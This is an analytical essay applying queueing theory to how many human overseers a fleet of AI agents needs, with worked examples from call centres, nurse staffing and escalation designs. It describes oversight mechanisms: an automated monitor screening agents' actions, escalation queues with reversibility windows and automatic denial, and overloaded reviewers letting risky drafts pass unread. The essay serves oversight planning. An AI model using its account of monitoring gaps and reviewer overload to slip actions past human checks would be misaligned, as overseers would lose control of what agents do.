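| k | Best β | Overseers by the rule | Cheapest number by Erlang C | Delay probability with the rule's number | Mean wait |
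|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 103 | 103 | 68% | 41 s |
| 1 | 0.84 | 108 | 108 | 33% | 7 s |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 117 | 117 | 6% | 0.7 s |
| 0.01 | 2.48 | 125 | 126 | 1% | 0.07 s |

The price of waiting varies a thousandfold in this table, but the headcount only rises from 103 to 125. A rough estimate of k is therefore enough, which helps because nobody knows k precisely. Suppose its true value is 1. With 108 overseers, the combined cost of staff and waiting equals that of 112.1 overseers. A manager who believed k was 0.5 would schedule 111 overseers, raising the total to 112.8, and one who believed it was 2 would schedule 106, raising it to 113.4. Misjudging k by a factor of two adds about 1% at most to the total cost.

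The manager can also find the exact number without β or g, by adding overseers as long as the next one shortens the average queue by more than k agents. At a load of 100, the 108th overseer shortens the queue by 1.37 agents and the 109th by just under one, so with k = 1 she stops at 108.

By the same calculation, the 115 overseers needed to keep the delay probability within 10% are the cheapest choice only if an hour of an agent's waiting costs between about five and seven times as much as an overseer's hour. That ratio might be right when a customer is on the line, but it is hard to defend for a batch of claims that nobody will look at until the next morning. A manager who copies a call centre's target for that kind of work is probably overstaffing.

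If waiting does little harm, the calculation results in very busy overseers, with 97% utilisation in the top row. It doesn't include whether people can judge requests well at that pace, which separately limits how small the headcount can be.

### Which prices lead to which regime

In a 2004 journal paper, Borst and colleagues based the whole theory on this trade-off. They looked for the headcount that minimises the combined cost of staff and waiting as the load grows, or alternatively the smallest headcount that keeps the cost of waiting below a given limit. Both approaches produced the same three regimes: quality-driven, efficiency-driven, and an intermediate one they called rationalised, which has the square-root margin.

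The regime depends on how the cost ratio k changes as the pool grows. If k stays constant, so does the best β, and the margin grows as √R. This is the normal case, since neither an overseer's wage nor the cost of a stopped claim depends on how many other agents the company runs.

When staff are expensive relative to waiting, g(β) is close to 1 and the quantity to minimise is close to kβ + 1/β. Its minimum is at β = 1/√k, which makes the margin √(R/k). For k = 10, this approximation gives β = 0.32, while the correct value is 0.31. The margin stays constant as the load grows only if k grows in proportion. At a load of 100, a single spare overseer is cheapest only if an overseer-hour costs at least 49 times as much as an hour of an agent's waiting. At a load of 1,000, the ratio has to be about 500.

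The quality-driven regime makes sense only if waiting is far more expensive relative to staffing. For small k, the best β grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln(1/k), so a margin proportional to the load is justified only if k shrinks exponentially as the load rises. Having 150 overseers for a load of 100 would be the cheapest choice if an hour of waiting cost roughly half a million times as much as an hour of an overseer's time. Waiting may be that expensive for some requests, such as an alarm from an agent that controls a chemical plant. A company could handle those separately instead of staffing as if every request were that urgent.

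Borst and colleagues also tested their approximations numerically. Over a wide range of parameters, from very small pools to extremely large ones, the rule's headcount was either optimal or off by one server. The theory alone does not guarantee this accuracy for a pool of ten, because a limit theorem only describes what happens as pools grow very large.

### Why the rule works in small pools

The delay probability does not converge very quickly. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues give its exact values for pools where the load is chosen to make β exactly 1. They compare these values with bounds and a corrected formula that two of them had worked out with Janssen.

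| Servers | Load | Exact delay probability | Lower and upper bound | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 38.2% | 36.6% to 39.4% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 3.21 | 29.1% | 28.9% to 29.3% | 30.2% |
| 10 | 7.30 | 27.0% | 26.9% to 27.1% | 27.5% |
| 100 | 90.5 | 23.8% | 23.8% to 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Limit | – | 22.3% | – | – |

The limit g(β) is too low by about a sixth with ten servers and by two fifths with one. D'Auria proved that the true delay probability is never below g(β), so the rule tends to give too few people. Rounding up is usually enough to correct this.

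The bounds come from keeping terms that the proof of the theorem throws away. In that proof, the chance of exactly s requests in an unlimited pool contains the factor e^(s(1 − ρ + ln ρ)), and the exponent tends to −β²/2. Janssen, van Leeuwaarden and Zwart keep the exponent as it is and call it −α²/2, so that

α = √(−2s(1 − ρ + ln ρ))

They also write γ for (1 − ρ)√s. Then 1/C is at least

ρ + γ × (Φ(α)/φ(α) + 2/(3√s))

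and exceeds this by at most γ ÷ (φ(α) × (12s − 1)). The term 2/(3√s) makes up for replacing the Poisson distribution, which is lopsided and takes only whole numbers, with a smooth bell curve. The 12s − 1 comes from the error in Stirling's formula. As the pool grows, α and γ both tend to β and the extra terms vanish, which leaves the Halfin–Whitt limit. For a pool of five the two bounds already differ by less than half a percentage point.

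Expanding the bounds for a large load gives the corrected formula:

C ≈ g(β) + (β/√R) × g(β)² × [1/3 + β²/6 + (Φ(β)/φ(β)) × (β/2 + β³/6)]

For β = 1 this is 0.223 + 0.141/√R. At a load of R = 100 it gives 23.7%, within a tenth of a percentage point of the Erlang C value.

An error of a sixth in the delay probability hardly affects the headcount, because the error and the effect of one more overseer both shrink as 1/√R. Adding an overseer raises β by 1/√R, which near β = 1 lowers the delay probability by about 0.397/√R. The rule understates that probability by 0.141/√R. Dividing the understatement by the effect of one overseer cancels √R and gives a shortfall of about 0.35 of an overseer, which is about the same for a load of 10 as for a load of 10,000.

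The shortfall grows with β, from about 0.15 of an overseer at β = 0.5 to 0.57 at β = 1.42, 0.76 at β = 1.74 and 1.2 at β = 2.37. It passes one overseer at about β = 2.1, where 2% of requests wait, which is why the rule misses by two at very strict ceilings. Adding the shortfall before rounding up corrects the rule in the cases where it failed. For a 5% ceiling at a load of 100, the corrected figure is 117.4 + 0.76 = 118.2, which rounds up to 119. For a 10% ceiling at the insurance company's original load of 10, the plain rule gives 14.5, which rounds up to 15 overseers. The correction raises that to 15.06, which rounds up to 16, the exact number.

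Similar results hold for costs. Borst and colleagues proved that the extra cost of following the rule instead of the true optimum becomes negligible relative to √R. Janssen and his co-authors showed that adding a suitable constant to the headcount makes the extra cost itself shrink as 1/√R. Randhawa later proved more generally that if the approximate cost stays within a bounded distance of the true cost as the system grows, the loss from acting on the approximation tends to zero. In the worst row of the cost table, scheduling 125 overseers instead of 126 raises the combined cost of the margin and the waiting by 0.1%.

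A manager with a spreadsheet can skip the approximation and run the Erlang recursion for her exact load. The formula is more useful for rough estimates and for seeing how the number of overseers changes with the load. Errors in estimating the load will usually matter more than the fraction of an overseer by which the two methods differ. For example, if she staffs for a load of 100 and the true load is 103, she is three people short.

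### Deadlines set by what can still be undone

The deadline for answering a phone call depends on the caller's patience, but the deadline for reviewing an AI agent's action can depend on the action itself. If the insurance company's agents pay small claims before asking for a review, and the bank can recall a payment for only ten minutes, an overseer has to catch a mistake within those ten minutes to get the money back. If the agents ask before paying, the deadline is how long the company can delay the payment without harm.

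*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) builds such a deadline into a design for controlling AI agents in regulated businesses. Software checks the designer's rules whenever an agent is about to act. Some rules block the action outright, while others, called escalation constraints, suspend it and send it to a human. Each escalation constraint has a reversibility window, the time within which the action can be undone without compounding cost. If no human has decided by the end of the window, the system denies the action.

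In the worked example, a purchasing agent tries to place an order for €50,000 or more. The system holds the order and sends it to a group of two procurement managers, who take six minutes on average. They have ten minutes to approve, refuse or change it. Besanson insists that the order be denied if they don't respond in time, because automatic approval would remove the human check whenever the managers were busiest. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and the paper treats having a human in the loop as a measurable property of the queue.

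The measurement uses the Erlang C formula, and oversight counts as too slow when the mean wait exceeds the reversibility window. This test is a useful warning sign, but it is too lenient as a staffing rule, because many requests can wait longer than the window even when the mean is well inside it. In Besanson's simulation of the purchasing agent, the two managers are busy about 42% of the time. The formula gives a mean wait of 77 seconds, far below the 600-second window, but about 3.6% of requests wait longer than the window before anyone opens them. If the managers were busy 79% of the time, the mean wait would still be just within the window, but 35% of requests would exceed it.

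The time a manager spends on the request matters even more, because it counts toward the ten minutes within which the agent needs a decision. If handling times are exponential with a mean of six minutes, 19% of requests take more than ten minutes even when nobody waits. With waiting included, the share is about a quarter. Hiring more managers cannot bring it below 19%. To do better, the company has to make reviews shorter or more predictable, or find a way to hold orders for longer. Real handling times probably vary less than exponential ones, which would lower these figures, but the company has to measure them to find out.

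The insurance company has the same problem on a smaller scale. With requests that average three minutes and a ten-minute window, 3.6% of requests would overrun even with unlimited staff. Increasing the number of overseers from 105 to 110 would lower the share only from 4.0% to 3.7%. By contrast, Besanson's sample specification gives a single reviewer four hours to approve a first-time supplier, and each review takes 30 minutes on average. Without a queue, only about one review in 3,000 would overrun, so staffing would determine how many requests time out.

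### One agent's requests or everybody's

In *SARC*, Besanson defines the arrival rate as the number of escalations per agent per unit of time, then divides it by the capacity of the whole group of managers. This formula is correct for one agent, but if n agents share the managers, the arrival rate has to be n times as large.

Suppose a second agent with the same workload as the one in the simulation starts sending requests to the same two managers. The managers are then busy 84% of the time, and the mean wait rises from 77 seconds to 14 minutes 23 seconds, well past the window. With a third such agent, the total work is more than two people can do. A designer who kept using the per-agent rate would calculate a mean wait of 77 seconds in all three cases.

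When the queue is too slow, Besanson's remedies include adding staff, blocking the action outright and tightening the condition that triggers an escalation. Tightening the condition could backfire because, according to the paper, it raises the number of escalations. It helps only if it makes the agent ask earlier in the task, which leaves more time to answer.

Besanson also recommends agents that take the rules into account when they plan, and so attempt fewer actions that need review. Besanson argues that a saturated pool gains more from halving its requests this way than from adding staff. The formula doesn't support this in general. For the two managers at 84% utilisation, halving the requests cuts the mean wait to 77 seconds, while adding one manager cuts it to 83 seconds. The better choice depends on whether improving the agent or hiring someone is cheaper.

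We can't tell from this how well the model fits real escalations. The simulation covered 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs and produced about 160 escalations per run, but the results do not include waiting times or time-outs. The paper's curve of waiting time against utilisation comes from the Erlang C formula.

### What automatic denial does to the queue

The Erlang C formula assumes that requests wait as long as necessary. Under Besanson's rule they leave after a fixed time, like callers who hang up. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues report that with impatient customers and a square-root margin, the delay probability still tends to a value between 0 and 1, and the share of customers who give up shrinks as 1/√R. In the limit, the only feature of the patience distribution that matters is its density at zero, which describes how readily people give up as soon as they see a queue.

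A fixed ten-minute time-out has a density of zero there, since no request leaves at once. So in a large pool with a positive margin, the limit is g(β) again and the three procedures for choosing β still apply. This is because waits in such a pool last seconds, so hardly any request is still in the queue after ten minutes.

In an understaffed pool, the queue grows for as long as requests keep coming, unless requests are denied automatically when the window ends. Automatic denial limits how long each request can wait, so the queue levels off however short of staff the pool is, and the excess requests end in denial. With three purchasing agents and two managers, the load is 2.52, and at least 21% of requests must be denied without a human decision. The true share would be higher, because managers would also spend time on requests that expire before the review is finished.

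A manager needs to count time-outs separately from refusals by a human, because the length of the queue can stay steady even when the pool isn't coping. They also affect the agent differently. In Besanson's design, a refusal sends the agent back to plan something else, while a time-out ends the whole run. If someone then restarts the task, the same request joins the queue again, and the load rises above what the manager planned for.

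## From the number of AI agents to the number of overseers

Until now the manager has known how many requests arrive in an hour. When she plans to run more agents, she has to estimate this from the number of agents and the help each one needs. If each agent's requests take up a share r of one overseer's time, n agents create an offered load of R = nr, and the square-root rule becomes

s(n) = nr + β√(nr)

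Ten times as many agents bring ten times as much work. Only the margin, the second term, grows more slowly, by a factor of 3.2. In the example below, a 100-fold increase in agents, from 10,000 to a million, requires 92 times as many overseers, although the rule's name might suggest only ten times as many.

### The ceiling on agents per overseer

Dividing the number of agents by the headcount gives

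n/s = 1 ÷ (r + β√(r/n))

As n grows, the second term in the bracket tends to zero and the ratio rises towards 1/r. The ratio also equals ρ/r, the utilisation divided by the per-agent load, so a pool could reach 1/r only if its overseers were never idle.

Suppose each agent asks for help every four hours and each request takes three minutes. Then r is 3/240, or 0.0125, and the ceiling is 80 agents per overseer. With β = 1, the rule and the Erlang C formula give these results:

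| Agents | Load | Overseers | Agents per overseer | Utilisation | Delay probability | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 3 | 33 | 42% | 16% | 16 s |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 17 | 59 | 74% | 17% | 7 s |
| 10,000 | 125 | 137 | 73 | 91% | 21% | 3 s |
| 30,000 | 375 | 395 | 76 | 95% | 22% | 2 s |

Most of the economy of scale comes early. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 lets each overseer handle 26 more agents, while going from 10,000 to 30,000 adds only three. To reach a share u of the ceiling, a pool needs a load of (βu/(1 − u))². With β = 1, that means about 6,500 agents for 90% of the ceiling, 29,000 for 95% and 784,000 for 99%. At 10,000 agents, each additional thousand agents requires about 13 more overseers, 12.5 for the extra work and 0.5 for the margin.

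In a large pool, r therefore affects the headcount much more than β does. At 30,000 agents, raising β from 0.5 to 2 increases the headcount from 385 to 414. If r is 10% higher than planned, the manager needs 433 overseers instead of 395.

Companies already run agents on this scale. In September 2026, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before the agents carried it out. It handled more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

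The number of people such a fleet needs depends almost entirely on which of these events reach a human. If overseers spent three minutes on each blocked action, the load would be about 1.4, but ten seconds on every decision would bring it to over 3,700. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 go to humans. Even if each of those 50 cases took a full working day, they would keep only two or three people busy around the clock. If people read all 100,000 transcripts for three minutes each, 30 would be busy around the clock. These figures exclude the researchers who set the agents' tasks and use the results, and who probably do much of the human work.

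### Counting requests

The per-agent load is the product of two averages:

r = requests per agent-hour × human hours per request

If 1,000 agents run for a week, they log 168,000 agent-hours. Suppose they make 42,000 requests in that time and overseers spend 2,100 hours handling those requests. On average, each agent then makes 0.25 requests an hour and each request takes 0.05 hours to handle, so r is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125.

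A short trial won't measure r accurately enough to staff a large pool. If handling times are exponential, an estimate of r from N requests has a relative standard error of about √(2/N). Half of the variance comes from the number of requests and half from how long they take. A trial with 100 agents over 24 hours produces about 600 requests, so the standard error is nearly 6%. That is a small fraction of one overseer for 100 agents, but 22 overseers for 30,000 agents, which is more than the safety margin of 20. The margin covers only the randomness of requests when r is known, so the manager has to allow for error in r separately.

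Few published measurements show how often agents need people, and none of those below gives requests per agent-hour. An Anthropic study from February 2026 examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary of the study on a forum of CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, that share rises to over 40% as users gain experience, although experienced users also interrupt more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so counting only interruptions would miss more than two thirds of these contacts. The number of requests also depends on the permission settings, because a user who stops approving each action individually removes most requests without any change in the agent.

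OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, more than half of the company's researchers' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That averages at least one intervention for every two tasks, or every eight to 16 hours of running time if the agent works at a person's pace. If it works ten times as fast, the interval falls to between 48 and 96 minutes. So a faster agent that needs the same help per task has a higher r, and each overseer can serve fewer such agents.

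OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation in mid-August. That is about 19 minutes of human time in total per agent-hour, so the average r there must be below 0.32. It could be far lower, because researchers also spend time on work other than supervising agents.

### Counting human time

A log of requests misses some of the human work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents and found four kinds of work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. Only some of this work begins with a request from the agent, so anyone measuring r should look for all four kinds. The share of each kind may differ elsewhere, since 12 of the 17 developers worked for the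 same large technology company.

Only requests that need a prompt answer require the square-root safety margin. Overseers can set limits at scheduled times and can often leave reviews of finished work for a quiet hour, so for these tasks the manager needs only enough paid hours to do the work.

Mistakes that escape review also take up human time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose tasks arrive at random. The team either does a task by hand or reviews a draft from an AI system, and an error that gets past the reviewer returns later as rework. The average human time for an AI-assisted task is then

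τ_A = review time + (probability that an error escapes) × (average rework time)

In their example, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing the AI's draft takes 30 minutes, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses, and correcting each of these takes about 2 hours 20 minutes. The average is therefore 51 minutes of human work per task. A manager who recorded only review time would miss 41% of the load.

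The team can keep up only if the human time required per hour is less than the time it can supply. Suppose λ tasks arrive per hour, each takes a time τ_H by hand, and the team supplies C hours of attention per hour. If the team can't do everything by hand, the share x of tasks that it gives to the AI must satisfy

x > (λτ_H − C) ÷ (λ(τ_H − τ_A))

With ten people and 11 tasks an hour, at least 61% of tasks must go to the AI to keep the queue from growing. With 12 tasks an hour, the required share is 111%, so the queue grows however the work is divided. If the manager counted only the 30-minute reviews, she would conclude that sending a third of the 12 tasks to the AI was enough.

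Shortening the reviews may not help much. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each further minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before. Suppose that half an hour of review catches 63% of errors, the rate they use in another example, and that a long enough review would catch all of them. Without any review, 41% of drafts would then fail, and the average task would need 57 minutes of rework. Reviews of about 19 minutes minimise the total time spent on review and rework, at 49 minutes per task, compared with 51 for half-hour reviews.

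Reviewers may still skip drafts when the queue is long. In the model, a reviewer opens a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds a threshold. That threshold rises when delaying the other tasks in the queue does more harm, and falls when errors do more harm or review is more effective. In one calculation, a larger share of risky drafts makes the team busier and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%, so drafts with a 25% chance of error go through unread. This is a prediction about a rational reviewer, not an observation, but it is a reason to be wary of handling times from an overloaded pool. Those times may reflect how long overseers had for each review rather than how long a proper review takes, which is what the manager needs to know.

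Rework also makes handling times more variable, which can lengthen waits even if the average handling time falls. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. In their example, a team works on one task at a time. If a task arrives every two hours on average, tasks wait 33 minutes when the team works by hand and 42 minutes when it uses the AI, although the AI saves 15% of the work. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the saving outweighs the added variability and the AI shortens the wait. The numbers are illustrative, and a large pool would have shorter waits in both cases. For headcount, r should include rework if the same overseers do it. If another department handles it, that department's load grows with the number of agents.

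### What a fixed headcount requires

To run more agents with the same number of overseers and the same delay probability, a company must reduce r. In the formula, s depends on n and r only through their product, so if n doubles, r must halve.

Seventeen overseers are enough for 1,000 agents that each send a three-minute request every four hours. If the same 17 oversee 10,000 agents, each agent can send a request only once every 40 hours, or each request can take only 18 seconds. With 30,000 agents, each can send a three-minute request only once every 120 hours. In all these cases, the requests create enough work to keep an average of 12.5 overseers busy.

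A smaller improvement slows the growth in headcount without stopping it. If n rises tenfold and r falls to a fifth, the load doubles to 25 and the company needs 30 overseers. The number of overseers grows roughly as the square root of the number of agents only if r falls in proportion to 1/√n, so that the load grows as √n. In that case, headcount grows more slowly than the number of agents because the agents have become more independent, not because the pool has become larger.

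Automated screening can lower r, but the remaining requests are likely to be the hard ones. Suppose a filter settles 90% of requests and the other 10% take 15 minutes each instead of three. The number of requests falls to a tenth, but the load only halves. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a related shift at Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck.

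### Agents that stop while they wait

In the standard model, requests arrive at the same rate however many agents are waiting. But an agent that stops for an answer can't make another request until the answer arrives. If 100 agents share a pool of overseers, at most 100 requests can be open at once, and each waiting agent lowers the rate of new requests.

Engineers have long studied the same situation in the machine interference problem, where a few mechanics look after a fixed number of machines that break down. De Véricourt and Jennings (2008), in *Dimensioning Large-Scale Membership Services*, adapted the theory of large pools to services with a fixed group of customers.

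In this finite-population model, r is the handling time divided by the average time an agent works between requests. When k agents need help, the other n − k are working, and each of them asks at rate rμ. So the count of requests goes up at rate (n − k)rμ, and down at rate kμ or sμ, as before. Balancing the steps up and down gives

π(k) = π(k − 1) × (n − k + 1)r/k for k up to s, and π(k) = π(k − 1) × (n − k + 1)r/s for k above s.

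If there were always a free overseer, each agent would alternate between working and getting help. It would spend a share

p = r/(1 + r)

of its time getting help. The number of agents getting help would follow a binomial distribution, with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). Here np is the load, and the square-root rule becomes

s = np + β√(np(1 − p))

For agents that work four hours between three-minute requests, this makes little difference. The rule gives 135 overseers for 10,000 agents, compared with 137 before. The two models differ much more for agents that need help often.

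Suppose 100 agents each work for 15 minutes and then need five minutes of help. Then r is 1/3 and p is 1/4. Each cycle lasts at least 20 minutes, because an agent does no work while an overseer is helping it, so the load is 25. A manager who assumes one request per agent every 15 minutes would instead calculate a load of 33.3. The table shows how many overseers each calculation gives if at most 20% of requests may wait, and how many requests would actually wait with that many overseers.

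| Calculation | Load | Standard deviation | Overseers | Share that really waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, a request every 15 minutes | 33.3 | 5.8 | 40 | 0.06% |
| Standard model, a request every 20 minutes | 25 | 5.0 | 31 | 11% |
| Finite population | 25 | 4.3 | 30 | 16% |

Most of the excess in the first row comes from using the wrong load. With the correct load, the standard model gives only one overseer more than needed.

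In the exact calculation, the share of requests that wait differs slightly from the share of time when every overseer is busy. An agent about to ask can't already be in the queue, so it meets a pool of only the other n − 1 agents. The last column allows for this. The difference disappears as the number of agents grows.

De Véricourt and Jennings also proved that the finite-population model has a Halfin–Whitt limit. With the margin in units of √(np(1 − p)), one can write the limiting delay probability as

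1 ÷ (1 + √p × h(β/√p) × Φ(β)/φ(β)), where h(x) = φ(x)/(1 − Φ(x))

When p is very small, √p × h(β/√p) is close to β, and the expression becomes the g(β) of the standard model. Because h(x) is always greater than x, the probability is lower than g(β) for every positive β. De Véricourt and Jennings used the same inequality to prove that when a large pool serves a fixed group of customers, fewer of them wait than in an open pool with the same load and headcount.

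### Too few overseers for a fixed number of agents

When a finite population has too few overseers, the queue can't grow without limit, but the agents do less work. If only 20 overseers look after the 100 agents, the overseers are busy almost all the time and finish 240 requests an hour. A working agent asks four times an hour, so on average about 60 agents are working, 20 are getting help and 20 are waiting. Each agent waits about five minutes per request and works 60% of the time instead of 75%.

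More agents wouldn't raise the output, because twenty overseers can restart only 240 agents an hour. That is enough to keep 60 working, whether the company runs 100 agents or 1,000. In general, s overseers can keep at most s/r agents working, which follows from the earlier limit of 1/r agents per overseer. In the example of agents that ask every four hours, 17 overseers can keep at most 1,360 working. The company would pay for any additional agents, but they would only lengthen the queue.

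*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same effect in medical trials. One example is Keheala, a service in Kenya for tuberculosis patients. Patients confirm each day that they have taken their medicine, and those who don't become eligible for a call from a human supporter. In the model, if the number of supporters stays fixed, the average benefit per patient begins to fall once enrolment passes a threshold. Beyond some point, enrolling more patients makes the trial less likely to detect the benefit, although a larger trial normally has more statistical power. Congestion could do more damage in a pool of overseers, because a paused agent usually needs an answer, whereas patients can recover without a call.

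Understaffing also makes the measured load too low, because agents make no new requests while they wait for an overseer. With 20 overseers, the log shows 240 requests an hour at five minutes each, which is a load of 20. A manager who adds a margin of √20 to that would raise the headcount to 25. The agents would then wait less and ask more often, and every overseer would still be busy when two thirds of the requests arrived. To avoid this, she should divide the number of requests by the hours the agents spend working rather than by clock hours. The result is four requests per working hour at any headcount.

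Sometimes waiting is cheap enough that a company should let the agents queue. If every request may wait for a time T, each agent's cycle becomes longer, and the headcount needed is roughly

s = np ÷ (1 + pμT)

With the 100 agents and a five-minute wait, this gives 20 overseers, five fewer than the load. De Véricourt and Jennings called this a "super" pooling effect in their 2008 working paper, *Nurse-to-patient ratios in hospital staffing*. In the standard model, the headcount can't be below the load, whatever the deadline.

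The cost calculations in *Dimensioning Large-Scale Membership Services* show how much the choice of model can matter. When an hour of staff time costs ten times as much as an hour of waiting, and 200 customers would each need help 90% of the time, the rule for the standard model schedules 122 servers too many. At the same cost ratio, it is never off by more than one server for customers who need help 10% of the time. The best headcount in the first case is far below the load, so the corrected square-root rule is also off there, by 98 servers. Where staffing near the load makes sense, the corrected rule is right to within one server, even for groups of two or four customers. An AI agent that needed help 90% of the time would hardly be worth running, so the extreme case matters mainly for agents on trial.

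A company can also change the number of agents it runs. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and colleagues, 2016) studied hospital wards where patients need a bed for their whole stay and a nurse several times during it. When the beds are full, new patients wait outside or go elsewhere. The paper recommends choosing the numbers of beds and nurses together, with a square-root margin for each. If a company limits how many agents can run at once, a paused agent still takes up a place, like a patient in a bed. If there are too few places, new tasks wait while overseers sit idle, and if there are too few overseers, paused agents fill the places. With p = 1/4 and a load of 25, the number of places would be 100 plus a multiple of 10.

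### Fixed ratios of staff to customers

Many rules set staffing as a ratio. California, for example, has required minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in its hospitals since 2004. According to the American Nurses Association's *Staffing Legislation Landscape Report*, the law requires one nurse for every five patients in medical and surgical units and one for every two in intensive care.

A fixed nurse-to-patient ratio makes the safety margin grow in proportion to the number of patients, but the margin only needs to grow with the square root of that number. A ratio that suits a medium-sized unit therefore gives a small unit too few nurses and a large unit too many.

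Technion seminar slides on de Véricourt and Jennings's *Nurse-to-Patient Ratios in Hospital staffing* use the example of a children's ward where each patient needs a nurse a quarter of the time. With one nurse for every four patients, there are just enough nurses to cover the average load. About two thirds of requests then have to wait, whatever the size of the unit, so service is consistent but poor. One nurse for every three patients leaves spare capacity, and service quality then depends on the size of the unit. The table gives exact results from the finite-population model.

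| Patients | Nurses at one to three | Share of requests that wait | Nurses needed to keep it within 10% | Patients per nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 6 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 19% | 11 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 20 | 9% | 20 | 3.0 |
| 120 | 40 | 2% | 37 | 3.2 |

The ratio of one nurse to three patients is right for a ward with 60 patients. The ward with 12 needs two more nurses than the ratio gives it, and the ward with 120 could manage with three fewer. Under a legal minimum, the small ward can still hire the two extra nurses, but the large ward must employ three it doesn't need. According to the slides, the mismatch grows as the tolerated wait gets longer or the share of patients who may exceed it gets smaller.

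In *Nurse Staffing in Medical Units* (2011), de Véricourt and Jennings concluded that good staffing differs significantly from California's nurse-to-patient ratios. Their simulations supported this when patients had different needs, handling times were not exponential, and delays made tasks take longer. In *Identifying Good Nursing Levels* (2011), Yankovic and Green let the number of patients vary and also found that inflexible ratios can lead to understaffing or overstaffing. The agreement between the two models makes the result more convincing, but both studies measured delays in getting help, not patients' health.

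A rule of one overseer for a fixed number of AI agents would have the same problem. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents that each send a request every four hours, finds that one overseer for every 76 agents works well, and recommends this ratio to a firm with 1,000 agents. The firm schedules 14 overseers when it needs 17. Then 59% of its requests wait, and the mean wait is 71 seconds instead of seven. If the large company instead copied the 17 per 1,000 that the small firm needs, it would put 510 overseers on duty when 395 are enough.

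A ratio also fails when the agents change. If a company with 10,000 of these agents adds 1,000 that ask every hour, the new agents are 9% of the fleet but create 29% of the work. The number of overseers should be the agents' total load, which is 175 here, plus a margin of about 13. A regulator who wants a rule based only on agent counts could set r for each kind of agent and require as many overseers as the total load plus its square root. This is almost as easy to calculate as a ratio, but the regulator would have to update r whenever the agents began to ask more or less often.

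## One shared pool or several separate ones

A company can change the size of its pools without changing the number of agents. Suppose the insurance company's offered load of 100 comes from ten departments, each with its own AI agents and a load of 10. Each department could have its own overseers, or a single group could answer requests from all ten, which is called pooling.

### Idle overseers in one department, a queue in another

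With 13 overseers, a department has at least one request waiting 22% of the time and at least one idle overseer 71% of the time. If the departments' requests are independent, the chance at any moment that one of any two departments has a queue while the other has an idle overseer is 31%. Across all ten departments, the chance that at least one has a queue while another has an idle overseer is 92%.

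In a shared pool, no overseer sits idle while a request waits. If the departments merged their 130 overseers, about 0.25% of requests would wait, instead of 29%. Few companies need service that good, so most would rather accept the same waits as before and employ fewer overseers.

### How many overseers pooling saves

Let k now stand for the number of pools, each with a load of R. Separate pools each need a margin of β√R, so together they need kβ√R. A single pool has a load of kR and needs a margin of β√(kR), which is smaller by a factor of √k. The load itself stays at kR, because pooling doesn't make any request quicker to handle. The saving is therefore

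β√R × (k − √k)

The table shows this for ten pools at β = 1, with every headcount rounded up.

| Load of each pool | Overseers in ten pools | Overseers in one pool | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 110 | 30 (21%) |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,032 | 68 (6%) |
| 1,000 | 10,320 | 10,100 | 220 (2%) |

Merging large pools saves more people than merging small ones, but a much smaller share of the staff, because the margin is a smaller part of a large pool's headcount. Before rounding, the saving can't exceed β/(√R + β) of the original headcount, however many pools merge. For β = 1, that limit is 24% when each pool has a load of 10 and 3% when each has a load of 1,000.

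About eight of the 30 overseers in the first row come from rounding, since each small pool needs 13.2 people and has to employ 14. Rounding up gives the small pools slightly better service by one measure, since 17% of their requests wait, compared with 24% in the pool of 110. The single pool would need 112 overseers to match the 17%, still 28 fewer than 140.

The company can get much of this saving without merging everything. If the ten departments pair up, they need 125 overseers, which achieves half the saving of a single pool. Two groups of five departments need 116 in total. That is only six more than a single company-wide pool needs, so a manager who meets resistance to a full merger could settle for two pools.

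*Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* describes the same economy of scale in terms of utilisation. A bigger group can keep its servers busier for the same quality of service. Here utilisation rises from 71% with 14 overseers to 91% with 110. The paper adds that more variable arrivals or handling times lower the utilisation a group can sustain. This matters for pooling because merging groups can mix requests of very different lengths.

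### The theorem and its conditions

Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, showed that when two pools with the same exponential handling times merge, the mean wait is never longer than the average of the separate pools' mean waits, weighted by their numbers of requests. Telephone engineers had taken the advantage of pooling for granted for decades, but Smith and Whitt found that nobody had proved it even for the standard model.

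One of their proofs compares the rates at which requests arrive and finish. For a given number of requests present, new ones arrive at the same rate whether or not the pools are merged. The merged pool finishes requests at least as fast, because with separate pools, servers in one are sometimes idle while requests wait in the other. The merged pool therefore tends to have fewer requests and, by Little's law, a shorter mean wait. A second proof, based on a theorem of Ronald Wolff, covers any pattern of arrivals and any distribution of handling times, but it requires that the distribution be the same in both pools and that arrivals not depend on the state of the queue.

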